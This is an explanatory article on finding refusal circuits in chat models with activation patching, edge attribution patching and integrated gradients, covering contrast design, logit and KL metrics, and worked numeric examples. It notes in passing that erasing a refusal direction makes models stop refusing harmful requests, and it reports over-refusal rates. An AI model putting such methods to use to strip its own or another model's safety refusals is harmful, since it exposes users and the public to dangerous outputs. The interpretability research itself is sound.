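# Localising refusal circuits in language models with edge attribution patching and integrated gradients

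## What a refusal circuit is and why people look for one

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. A refusal circuit is the part of a model's network that a researcher claims produces these refusals largely on its own. Looking for such circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

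Refusal is when a model declines to do what a prompt asks, normally because the request is harmful. Over-refusal is refusal of harmless prompts, and researchers report it as a percentage of a harmless test set. Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts should be reported together, because a model that declines everything scores 100% on harmful prompts but is useless. Models also decline requests that leave out a needed detail or ask for something the model cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) study all these kinds of refusal together in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Research on circuits has mostly focused on refusals based on harm or policy.

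### The transformer as a graph

A chat model is a transformer, a network that takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and carries that vector through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. They describe it as a communication channel between layers because it does no processing of its own. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write it next.

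Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from the stream at one position and writing to it at another. The MLP block works on each position separately. "Reading" means multiplying the stream by a matrix, and "writing" means adding a vector to it.

Each part of the model adds its output to those of the parts before it, so the input to any part is a sum with one term for each earlier part. A researcher can replace one term without changing the others, so it is reasonable to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge is the route from one node's output to a later node's input, and each node has an edge to every node downstream of it.

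GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it. The count is so high because each head has separate inputs for queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies. Chat models have even more edges. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, worked with 124,441 edges in Llama 3.2 3B and 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B, even after leaving out the earlier layers of both.

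### Patching a harmless request

To find out which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, researchers compare two forward passes through it, a clean run that shows the behaviour and a corrupted run that does not. In activation patching, they copy an activation (the numbers one part outputs) from one run into the same place in the other and measure how the model's output changes.

*Refusal mechanisms*, an early post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, gives a small example using Llama-2-7b-chat. The clean prompt asks how to make a bomb, and the corrupted prompt asks how to make a pie. The experimenters wrote 16 prompts of each kind, changing only the object so that the two sets differ in little besides harmfulness. They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the end of the prompt. Pairs matched this closely depend on a template, and *Beyond Patching* (2026)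 notes that they are much harder to build for natural prompts.

The first word of an answer can be a reasonable guide to whether the whole answer is a refusal. In the stored answers of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that also accepts audio, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I", according to *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026).

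The experimenters then ran the model on the pie prompt and replaced chosen activations with those from the bomb run. The effect of a patch is the score of the patched pie run minus the score of the ordinary pie run. Two of the jumps in score were expected, because an early patch at the word "pie" effectively changes it to "bomb", and a late patch at the last token copies the bomb run's answer. The unexpected jump was at a token in the marker that closes the user's turn, which has no meaning of its own. When the stream was patched there at layer 9, the model still referred to pie but refused to explain "how to make a pie or any other harmful or illegal item".

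Most of that signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and the experimenters selected the six strongest. Patching only those six had a partial effect: the model agreed to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. When they doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused outright.

Those six heads are sufficient to cause refusal, but the model can also refuse without them. Andy Arditi, who worked on the experiments, reported in a comment that the team ran a harmful prompt with the six heads set to their outputs from a harmless prompt, and separately with the heads removed. The model still refused strongly both times. Other routes through the network must therefore produce refusal too, so the six heads alone are not the refusal circuit.

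*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also reports an experiment in which no single head controlled refusal on its own. It describes patching one head at a time, from a prompt that the model answers into one that it refuses. The strongest heads each flipped 3 of 49 over-refusals. None of the 15 heads flipped any of 10 refusals of harmful prompts, though 10 is a small sample.

Researchers therefore look for sets of parts that work together, called circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of nodes and edges, running from the input to the logits, that a researcher claims produces a behaviour largely on its own. To test the claim, Hanna and colleagues run the model on a clean prompt, but set every edge outside the circuit to its value from the corrupted run. They then measure faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains.

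Cheng and colleagues studied refusal under a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations while it runs to raise or lower a behaviour. They found that 8% to 11% of the edges were enough to keep 85% of the vector's effect on refusal. That is a small fraction, but the number of edges ranges from 900 in Gemma 2 2B to 16,100 in Qwen 3 8B, far too many to take in from a diagram. The circuit behind a model's ordinary refusals, without a steering vector, could be larger or smaller.

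Activation patching takes too much compute to find such circuits, because every edge needs its own forward pass. Testing the 195,865 edges of Qwen 3 8B on only 100 prompt pairs would take almost 20 million passes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its refinement using integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimate the effects of all the patches from a handful of passes.

### A direction is not a circuit

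Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result about refusal inside a model in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction in activation space that largely governed refusal. They computed it by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding this direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made the model stop refusing harmful ones, so tools for locating refusal can be used to weaken it as well as strengthen it.

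Two years later Joad and colleagues argued that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. In three chat models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Several pairs were close to a right angle.

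But the 11 directions had almost the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to the residual stream. Whichever direction they used, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Rates that close to 100% would hide most differences, but the directions also showed the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones as they raised the strength from weak settings. The wording of the refusals did differ. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, while the safety directions produced replies about harm and illegality.

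Erasing the directions separated them better. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unanswerable for other reasons. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a core of features that the different kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features tied to one style or subject.

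The 2024 finding still seems to hold as a result about control, since a single adjustment does turn refusal up and down, but it is less accurate as a description of what is inside the model. The revision is also limited, because it covers three fairly small models, and Joad and colleagues say they did not set out to establish causal mediation. Anyone looking for a circuit needs to narrow "refusal" first, because a circuit found with bomb-and-pie prompts may not be the one at work when a model declines a question for lack of information.

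A circuit identifies which attention heads and MLP blocks write a direction into the residual stream, and which later components read it and turn it into "I'm sorry". Even a perfect account of the directions would not identify these components. A direction describes what the residual stream represents, but the stream is a sum of many components' outputs, and the sum does not show which of them contributed the direction or which later ones use it.

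One way to look for a refusal circuit is to start from a refusal direction in the residual stream and work back to the model components that affect it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) removes attention heads and MLP blocks and measures how much the stream's projection onto the direction changes. It presents the result as a list of components that affect this measurement, not as a full account of the circuit. Such a list omits the edges between components, as well as the components that affect refusal only after the direction is already in the stream.

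### What people want the circuit for

People look for refusal circuits partly to understand how models refuse. *Refusal mechanisms* hypothesises that the model first represents the task, then computes in its early to middle layers whether the task is harmful, and only later combines the two into an answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a similar division, with harmfulness in the early layers and the execution of refusal in later ones. A circuit would test this kind of account, which predicts edges from the parts that detect harm to the parts that produce the opening words of a refusal.

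Auditing is a more practical reason to look for refusal circuits. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that transplanted weights between models. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLP blocks, and layers 8 to 11 repeatedly stood out as important. If so few weights account for so much of the behaviour, that would help explain why safety training is brittle, and a developer would know which weights to inspect after any further training. However, the transplants show where a model stores refusal, not how it computes whether to refuse. An auditor who wants to know why a model refused one prompt but answered a similar one needs to understand that computation, which a circuit is supposed to describe.

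The third use is to strengthen refusal on chosen topics. A company may want its model to decline requests for legal opinions, which many models answer by default, while still answering harmless questions. Steering vectors tend to make models refuse harmless questions too. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, measured over-refusal of 0.4% to 1.4% in six unmodified models and of 22.2% to 68.0% under ordinary steering. Steering also adds computation to every answer, because the vector has to be applied each time the model runs. Fine-tuning the whole model avoids this extra computation, but it can change weights that have nothing to do with refusal. A developer who has located a refusal circuit can confine the change to that circuit, and C-Δθ uses EAP-IG to choose which weights to change.

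A researcher first chooses two runs to compare and a quantity to measure, then scores the connections and tests whether the best-scoring ones reproduce refusal when the rest of the network is corrupted. Only a circuit that passes this test is worth examining to learn where its parts lie and what they do. A developer who goes on to restrict a weight update to the circuit still has to check how the change affects refusal, over-refusal and general abilities.

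## Choosing the two runs to compare and the quantity to measure

Attribution methods such as EAP-IG give high scores to whatever differs between two runs and affects the chosen measure. If the clean prompt is about bombs and the corrupted prompt is about pies, a part of the model may score highly because it responds to explosives, to danger in general, or to the decision to refuse. The scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. The choice of runs therefore determines what "refusal circuit" means in a study, and two studies can find different circuits in the same model without either being wrong.

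Ideally the two runs would differ only in whether the model refuses or complies, but whatever causes the refusal will also differ. Researchers have varied the prompt, the opening words of the answer, or the model's activations, and each choice introduces a different alternative explanation for a high attribution score.

### A harmful prompt against a harmless one

The most direct contrast is between a harmful prompt and a harmless one, such as the bomb and pie prompts. The researcher adds nothing to the model or to its answer, so any refusal is the model's own. A well-matched pair also keeps the wording and length of the request fixed. But topic and harmfulness change along with the refusal, so a part that only detects talk of weapons can score as highly as one that helps to produce "I'm sorry".

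In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) use 64 such pairs to score the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one of the numbers a layer outputs. They argue that scoring harmful prompts alone would pick out rows that process any prompt, while comparing them with harmless prompts cancels what the two have in common.

Eswar and colleagues score each prompt separately instead of patching activations from one run into the other. They measure how strongly each row pushes the model towards compliance, then average the results over the harmful prompts and over the harmless ones. They convert each average into a percentile rank within the row's layer and subtract the harmless rank from the harmful one. A row at the 95th percentile on harmful prompts and the 40th on harmless ones gets 0.55, while a row at the 95th on both gets zero, even if its raw influence is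 three times as large on harmful prompts. A penalty also lowers the scores of rows that matter for predicting ordinary text. The top rows therefore favour compliance mainly on harmful prompts, and the researchers test them by setting them to zero and checking whether the model refuses more.

The better the prompts match, the more of the topic this subtraction cancels. Eswar and colleagues take their pairs from a public dataset and call them matched. But Kasliwal and colleagues, who use the same dataset for C-Δθ, describe its harmless part as a single generic set of helpful instructions alongside five harm categories. If a legal question is paired with an unrelated instruction, the scores still reflect the legal topic.

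The harmful prompt may also fail to produce a refusal. Before any edit, Llama 3.1 8B refused 48.8% of the hate prompts that Eswar and colleagues tested but only 2.4% of the legal ones. Comparing legal prompts with harmless prompts in that model therefore mostly compares two sets of compliant runs. That is acceptable for finding rows that favour compliance, but it can reveal little about how the model refuses legal questions.

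Harmfulness is harder to remove than topic, because a model presumably has to detect harm before it can refuse because of it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* also contrasts harmful with harmless prompts, and handles the problem by scoring parts only in the five layers where patching had the largest effect on refusal. Its reasoning is that scores in early layers would reflect concepts of harmfulness learned in pre-training, before the model was trained to refuse. Restricting the layers makes the result easier to interpret, but excludes harm detection from the circuit in advance. Whether harm detection belongs in a refusal circuit depends partly on how the circuit is defined, so a study should state its definition.

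### The same prompt with two different openings

C-Δθ keeps the prompt fixed and changes the start of the answer. Kasliwal and colleagues collected more than 100 refusal openings and more than 100 compliant ones, which they call templates, and they draw one of each kind for every harmful prompt. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt followed by the refusal template. In the corrupted run, it reads the same prompt followed by the compliance template. As an invented example, the refusal template might be "I'm sorry, but" and the compliance template "Sure, here is". They compute the measurement from the model's prediction of the token after the template.

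Both runs contain the same request, so topic and harmfulness alone can no longer explain a difference between them. The method also provides a refusal run for prompts that the model would normally answer, and it does not need a separate classifier to label answers as refusal or compliance.

The drawback is that the refusal has already begun when the measurement starts, so a part can score highly because it helps to continue a sentence in the direction it was already going. Grammar alone makes different words likely after "I'm sorry, but" than after "Sure, here is", whatever the request was. Drawing from 100 templates averages out the quirks of individual phrases, but every clean run still contains a refusal opening and every corrupted run a compliant one.

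This contrast also gives a part of the model no credit for recognising a harmful request while the model is processing the prompt. In these models a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The template comes after the prompt, so the two runs have exactly the same activations at every prompt token. EAP-IG multiplies a gradient by the difference in activation between the runs, which is zero at those tokens. A part working at the template's tokens can still use information from the prompt, and it will get a score if it does this differently after the two openings.

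The result is closer to a circuit for continuing a refusal than one for deciding to refuse. That may be enough for C-Δθ, which uses the circuit to choose which weights to edit and then trains those weights on the same two sets of templates. The circuit is weaker evidence about why an unedited model refuses one request and answers another.

Kasliwal and colleagues describe the two runs somewhat inconsistently. In both their overview and their setup, they write that circuit discovery pairs a harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, but their equation for the two runs uses a single harmful prompt with two templates. The difference matters because pairing different prompts would let harm detection into the circuit, while changing only the template largely keeps it out. The equation is probably the better guide to the experiments, since it is more specific and fits the scoring formula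 that follows it. They plan to release their training code, which could settle the question.

### The same prompt with and without a steering vector

Cheng and colleagues keep the whole text fixed and change the model's activations. They compute a steering vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, using the same method Arditi and colleagues used for their refusal direction, and add it to every token's activations at one layer. The steered run is the clean run and the unsteered run is the corrupted one. Adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, they subtract the vector so that the model complies, which makes the clean run the one without a refusal.

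Because both runs use the same text, differences between them cannot come from the input's topic or wording, but they can come from effects of the vector other than refusal. Steering raised Gemma 2 2B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 12.8 to 17.6 on the Pile, a large collection of general text. This means the vector was disturbing ordinary prediction as well as refusal. The vector also comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, so it may introduce a difference in harmfulness between the runs. When Cheng and colleagues translated the effects of their steering vectors on individual attention heads into vocabulary, the top words included some related to harmfulness and others related to refusal.

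Activations in the layers before the steering point are identical in both runs, so those layers cannot be part of the circuit. Steering starts at layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B. The method therefore shows how the later layers turn artificial steering into a refusal. A natural refusal may use the same route, but comparing these two runs cannot establish that it does.

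### The logit difference

Scoring also requires a single number that measures how strongly the model favours refusal in a run. The usual choice is a logit difference, such as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" in the bomb-and-pie experiment. A difference of 3 means "Sorry" is about 20 times as likely as "Sure" to come next, because e³ is about 20.

A single pair of tokens misses other ways of refusing. Eswar and colleagues use two sets, drawn from lists of up to 40 phrases each. One contains the first tokens of refusal phrases such as "I must decline" and "Unfortunately", and the other those of compliant phrases such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". Their text defines the measure as the highest logit in the refusal set minus the highest in the compliance set, but their algorithm subtracts the average of one set from the average of the other. Invented logits for three tokens of each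 kind show how these differ:

| Possible first token | Type | After a harmful prompt | After a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | refusal | 14 | 8 |
| Sorry | refusal | 11 | 6 |
| Unfortunately | refusal | 8 | 4 |
| Sure | compliance | 9 | 15 |
| Here | compliance | 7 | 12 |
| Absolutely | compliance | 5 | 9 |

With the highest logits, the harmful prompt scores 14 − 9 = 5 and the harmless one scores 8 − 15 = −7. With averages, the scores are 11 − 7 = 4 and 6 − 12 = −6. Both versions clearly separate the two runs.

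Suppose that patching one edge from the harmful run into the harmless run has a single effect, raising the logit for "Unfortunately" from 4 to 7. The average version rises from −6 to −5, so the edge accounts for a tenth of the gap between the runs. The highest-logit version stays at −7 because "I" is still the top refusal token at 8, so the edge scores zero. The highest logits reflect what the model is most likely to write, while the averages also count words it would rarely choose. Anyone repeating the work needs to know which version produced the scores.

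Both versions depend on the token lists. The token "I" can start a refusal such as "I can't help with that", but in some models it may also start "I'd be happy to help". Neither version counts a refusal that starts with a word outside the list. Cheng and colleagues avoid fixed lists by taking the logit of the token the steered run would choose and subtracting the logit of the token the unsteered run would choose. But those two tokens may have nothing to do with refusal, and could be two ways of starting the same sentence.

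### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary, so it needs no token lists. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over every token t, of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t)). It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. *Beyond Patching* recommends it for tasks with many acceptable answers, where no single pair of tokens captures the behaviour. Refusal fits this description because a refusal can begin in many ways.

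In C-Δθ, P is the prediction of the clean refusal run, and Q is the prediction of the same run after a patch from the compliant run. A large KL divergence means the patch has moved the model away from its refusal prediction, but it does not show which tokens gained probability. Suppose the clean run gives 90% to a refusal token, 5% to a compliance token and 5% to an unrelated token. One patch halves the refusal token to 45% and raises the compliance token to 50%. Another also halves the refusal token but raises the unrelated token to 50%. The KL divergence is 0.51 in both cases, although only the first patch made compliance more likely.

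Cheng and colleagues define a directional version as the KL divergence from the corrupted prediction to the patched one, minus the KL divergence from the clean prediction to the patched one. In the example, suppose the corrupted run assigns 90% probability to the compliance token and 5% to each of the others. The directional measure is 2.46 for the unpatched refusal run. It falls to −0.09 after the patch towards compliance but only to 1.87 after the patch towards the unrelated token, so it distinguishes the two patches.

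On Gemma 2 2B, circuits chosen with the directional measure were about as faithful as those chosen with the logit difference, and Cheng and colleagues kept the logit difference because it is better established. This result is some evidence that both measures work, but it provides little evidence about ordinary KL. Ordinary KL has the further problem that its gradient is zero where the two distributions are equal.

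### One token or the whole answer

A researcher can take the measurement at one position or at many. Eswar and colleagues use the end of the prompt, where the model is about to choose the first word of its answer. Kasliwal and colleagues also use one position, but it comes after the template, so they score the first token the model generates and not the first word of the answer. Measuring at a single position takes little compute, and the first word often reveals whether the model will refuse. But it misses answers that start politely and refuse in the second sentence, and answers that help but add a warning, as Llama-2 did with the pie.

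Cheng and colleagues extend the scoring to whole answers. They generate a full response from the steered model, always choosing the most likely token. Then they use teacher forcing: they feed that response to both the steered and unsteered models, one more token at each step, and record what each model predicts next. Without teacher forcing, the two models would soon generate different texts, and comparing them token by token would no longer be useful.

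Suppose a user asks how to bake bread and the steered model answers "I cannot help with that." At the first position, the steered model predicts "I" and the unsteered model predicts "Baking", so the method includes this position. Both models then receive "I". The steered model predicts "cannot" and the unsteered model predicts "would", so the method includes this position too. After "I cannot", both predict "help". The measure is then the logit of "help" minus itself, which is zero in every run, so the method skips this position. In practice, one computation over the finished response gives the scores for all positions.

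Each edge's final score is its average over the remaining positions in all the responses. For Gemma 2 2B, 40,473 of 153,896 positions remained, about a quarter. Cheng and colleagues also repeat the process with the unsteered model's answer as the forced text and the unsteered run as the clean one, which measures movement away from the steered behaviour. With both harmful and harmless prompts, this gives four sets of responses, two of refusals and two of compliant answers.

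In Llama 3.2 3B, the two sets of refusals contributed 1,643 positions to the average, and the two sets of compliant answers contributed 14,351. If every position counts equally, about 90% of the evidence for the refusal circuit comes from text in which the model is complying. Two likely reasons for the imbalance are that refusals are short and that a model given "I cannot" tends to continue the refusal without any steering, so the two runs soon agree. The imbalance may do little harm, since circuits found from each of the four sets separately were also largely faithful, and no one type of set was consistently best.

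Late positions may add more noise than information. After 100 words of an answer, the steered and unsteered models can disagree about phrasing while agreeing about whether to help. Using the directional KL measure, Cheng and colleagues dropped positions where the two models' predictions differed only slightly. A moderate threshold, which left 31,100 positions, gave marginally more faithful circuits than keeping every position, while a strict one, which left 2,423, gave marginally less faithful circuits. When they trained steering vectors on 512-token responses, using only the first 64 tokens gave significantly better results, which they suggest is because refusal usually appears early. Scoring the first few dozen tokens would be a reasonable compromise.

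### Checks before scoring

The behaviour has to be present in one run and absent from the other. A researcher can check this by generating full answers, then discard the pairs that fail. Cheng and colleagues kept only the prompts on which steering turned a refusal into compliance or the reverse. For Gemma 2 2B, this left 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 99 of 100 harmless ones. The discarded prompts are still worth examining, since a model that still refuses despite the steering may be using a route outside the circuit.

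The measure should also change sign between the two runs. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how models close brackets in code, keeps a pair only if the corrupted prompt reverses the order of the two target logits. The equivalent test for refusal is a positive logit difference in the refusing run and a negative one in the complying run. If many pairs fail this test even though the model's full answers refuse and comply as expected, the token lists probably do not suit the model.

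The tokens of the two runs must also line up, because EAP-IG subtracts one run's activations from the other's at each position. The steering contrast meets this condition automatically. If the runs use prompts or templates of different lengths, the method compares activations at unrelated words after the first mismatch.

A control contrast can show how much of the result is unrelated to refusal. If the original contrast is between two prompts, the researcher can score two harmless requests on different topics. If it is between templates, the researcher can attach the same refusal and compliance openings to harmless prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues combined 100 harmless prompts with 100 templates of each type in this way to compute the steering vectors for two of their baselines. Parts of the model that score just as highly in the control are probably responding to the topic or to the opening.

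The test used to judge the finished circuit should rely on different cues from the measure used to find it. Eswar and colleagues note that their logit difference and their refusal classifier both respond to the opening words of refusals, so a model that had learned only to start its answers that way could satisfy both. They think this is unlikely because their edits carried over to 45 harm categories in a separate benchmark, but they regard a judge that handles more varied refusals as the definitive check.

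## Scoring every connection with gradients

Copying each edge's corrupted value into the clean run, one edge at a time, takes 32,491 forward passes for each pair of prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass, which is also used in training, computes how a small change in each number inside the model would change the output.

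### From patching to a single gradient

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended it to edges, starting its derivation from activation patching.

Take an edge from node u to node v. Let a be the output of u in the clean run and a′ its output in the corrupted run. The input to v, called h here, is a sum of the outputs of earlier nodes. Patching this one edge therefore changes v's input from h to h + (a′ − a) and leaves every other term alone. If M is the measure of refusal, treated as a function of v's input, a Taylor expansion gives its value after the patch:

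M(h + a′ − a) = M(h) + (a′ − a) · g + terms in higher powers of (a′ − a)

Here g is the gradient of M with respect to v's input in the clean run. It lists how fast M would change if each number in that input rose slightly. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Dropping the higher powers leaves the EAP score, an estimate of how much M changes when the edge is patched:

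score(u → v) = (a′ − a) · g

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. Node u writes (2, 1) in the refusing run and (0.5, 1) in the complying run, and the gradient g is (0.8, −3). The difference a′ − a is (−1.5, 0), so the score is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0 × −3 = −1.2. Patching the edge should lower the refusal measure by about 1.2, which means the edge supports refusal. The second number has the steeper gradient, but it is the same in both runs, so it adds nothing to the score.

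The researcher computes this product at every token in a prompt, adds up the results, and averages the totals over many prompt pairs. The two forward passes give a and a′ for every node, and the backward pass gives g at every node's input. All edges into the same input share the same g, so each edge then needs only a dot product, which takes far less compute than a forward pass.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak fit, with an R² of 0.27. The slope of the best-fitting line suggested that EAP made effects look about twice as large as they were. For the edges with the most inflated scores, they moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one and found that the measure followed a curve. EAP overestimated these effects because it extends the slope at the clean end in a straight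 line.

EAP still ranked edges well. On two of three tasks, it was better than ACDC, an automated search that uses real patching, at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Inflating many scores by a similar factor barely changes the ranking, but an error that sets an important edge's score to zero removes that edge from the circuit.

### Where the gradient is zero

Suppose part of a model computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Let x be 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching changes the output by −1, from 1 to 0. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the EAP score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, which wrongly implies that patching the input has no effect.

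Transformers contain many such plateaus. An attention head divides 100% of its attention among tokens, and once one token has nearly all of it, small changes in the head's input barely affect the split. A probability-based measure also flattens when the model is almost certain to refuse. EAP scores may therefore be least reliable on the most clear-cut refusals, which are the natural ones to start with.

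If the metric is KL divergence, plain EAP gives every edge a score of exactly zero. Let P be the clean run's prediction and Q the prediction of the run under test. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of a token t is Q(t) − P(t). EAP takes its gradient in the unpatched clean run, where Q and P are the same, so the gradient is zero for every token and therefore at every node. Real patching would still raise the KL divergence, but that rise comes entirely from the higher-order terms that EAP drops. Syed and colleagues avoided KL for this reason. C-Δθ uses it, so plain EAP could not have produced its scores.

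### Averaging gradients between the two runs

EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average of gradients, each taken at a different blend of the corrupted and clean inputs. Hanna and colleagues adapted it from integrated gradients, a 2017 method for finding which parts of an input affect a network's output. If M depends on an edge anywhere between the two inputs, the gradient should be nonzero at some point between them.

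Let e be the clean input and e′ the corrupted one, both as token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer). With m steps, the score is:

score(u → v) = (a′ − a) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here gₖ is the gradient of M at v's input when the model runs on the blend e′ + (k/m)(e − e′). The last blend, where k = m, is the clean input, so with one step the formula is identical to EAP.

The computation for one prompt pair goes as follows:

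1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the output of every node at every token.
2. Do the same for the clean input, and subtract to get a′ − a for every node.
3. For each k from 1 to m, run the model on the blended embeddings, compute M, and run a backward pass to get the gradient at every node's input.
4. Average the m gradients at each input.
5. For each edge, take the dot product of u's difference with v's average gradient at each token, and add up the results.

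A blend halfway between "bomb" and "pie" is a vector that corresponds to no word, but the model can process it like any other embedding. With five steps, each pair needs at most seven forward passes and five backward passes, regardless of the number of edges.

The toy function shows the effect of averaging. The table counts the slope at the kink, x = 1, as zero.

| Method | Values of x where the slope is measured | Average slope | Score |
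|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching | none | none | −1 |
| EAP | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, 2 steps | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, 3 steps | 0.67, 1.33, 2 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| EAP-IG, 10 steps | 0.2, 0.4, and so on up to 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| EAP-IG, 100 steps | 0.02, 0.04, and so on up to 2 | 0.49 | −0.98 |

The scores approach −1 because the function has a single input, and that input moves in a straight line from 0 to 2. In a transformer, EAP-IG moves the embeddings in a straight line but takes gradients at later nodes, whose activations follow curved paths. More steps therefore don't necessarily bring the score closer to the result of patching.

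Suppose the input x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, a node computes a = x², and the output is a². Patching the node changes the output from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The gradient of the output with respect to a is 2a. EAP uses the gradient only at a = 1 and estimates the change as −2. EAP-IG estimates −0.88 with five steps and −0.77 with ten, and approaches −0.67 as the number of steps grows. The error remains because EAP-IG averages gradients at points evenly spaced in x, and the corresponding values of a bunch near zero.

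For the same reason, the scores of all the edges need not add up to the total difference between the two runs. They do add up in the original integrated gradients method, because it averages the gradient while varying an input and then multiplies by the change in that same input. Even without this difference, the scores would not add up for edges in series. If the only route through a model runs along two edges in a row, patching either one removes the whole effect, so each should get the full score and the sum is twice the effect. An edge with 5% of the total score therefore does not necessarily account for 5% of refusal.

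A variant by Samuel Marks and colleagues interpolates the activations inside the model instead of the embeddings, which would fix the x² example. But changing activations in one layer disturbs the layers after it, so the variant needs separate passes for each layer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give the number of passes as the number of steps times the number of layers. A model with 32 layers would need roughly 160 passes, compared with 5 for ordinary EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions worked about equally well on GPT-2 small.

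Cheng and colleagues interpolate the strength of the steering vector instead of the embeddings, which are the same in both runs because the text is the same. With ten steps, they take gradients at 10% of full strength, 20%, and so on up to 100%. The only other change is that they reverse the subtraction, so a positive score means the edge pushes the model towards the steered behaviour.

### How many steps to use

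Hanna and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 steps on three tasks. With two steps, the circuit was unfaithful on one task, in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. With three or more steps, the circuits were about equally faithful on all three tasks. Hanna and colleagues chose five to leave a margin. Mueller and colleagues also use five, and Cheng and colleagues use ten.

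These step counts are low for integrated gradients, whose inventors recommended 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the exact average. Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few are enough. First, finding a circuit only requires the right edges to rank near the top, so their scores can be inaccurate. Second, the clean and corrupted prompts are probably much closer together than the photograph and black image usually compared in image research.

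The second reason may be weaker for refusal, because an apology and "Sure" differ at every token of the opening, whereas changing "key" to "keys" alters one token slightly. With a KL measure, the gradient is also zero at the last blend, which is the clean input, so three steps give only two useful gradients. Researchers can choose a step count for refusal without relying on results from GPT-2 small by doubling the number of steps and checking whether the top-ranked edges change.

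Hanna and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline that averages two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run. EAP-IG with five steps beat it on only one of six tasks. The baseline includes the corrupted end of the path, which EAP-IG leaves out, and including it seems to matter more than including the points in between. The baseline gives exactly −1 on the toy function, but only because the kink happens to be halfway along the path. With a clean value of 4 instead of 2, it gives −2, while EAP-IG gives −0.8 with either five or ten steps.

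### EAP-IG against patching and plain EAP

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues built circuits in GPT-2 small from three sets of scores (EAP, EAP-IG and real patching) and compared how much of the model's behaviour each circuit preserved. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. The gap was largest in subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and little else works without that edge. It had also selected many attention heads with no incoming edges, and once the researchers removed these heads, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty.

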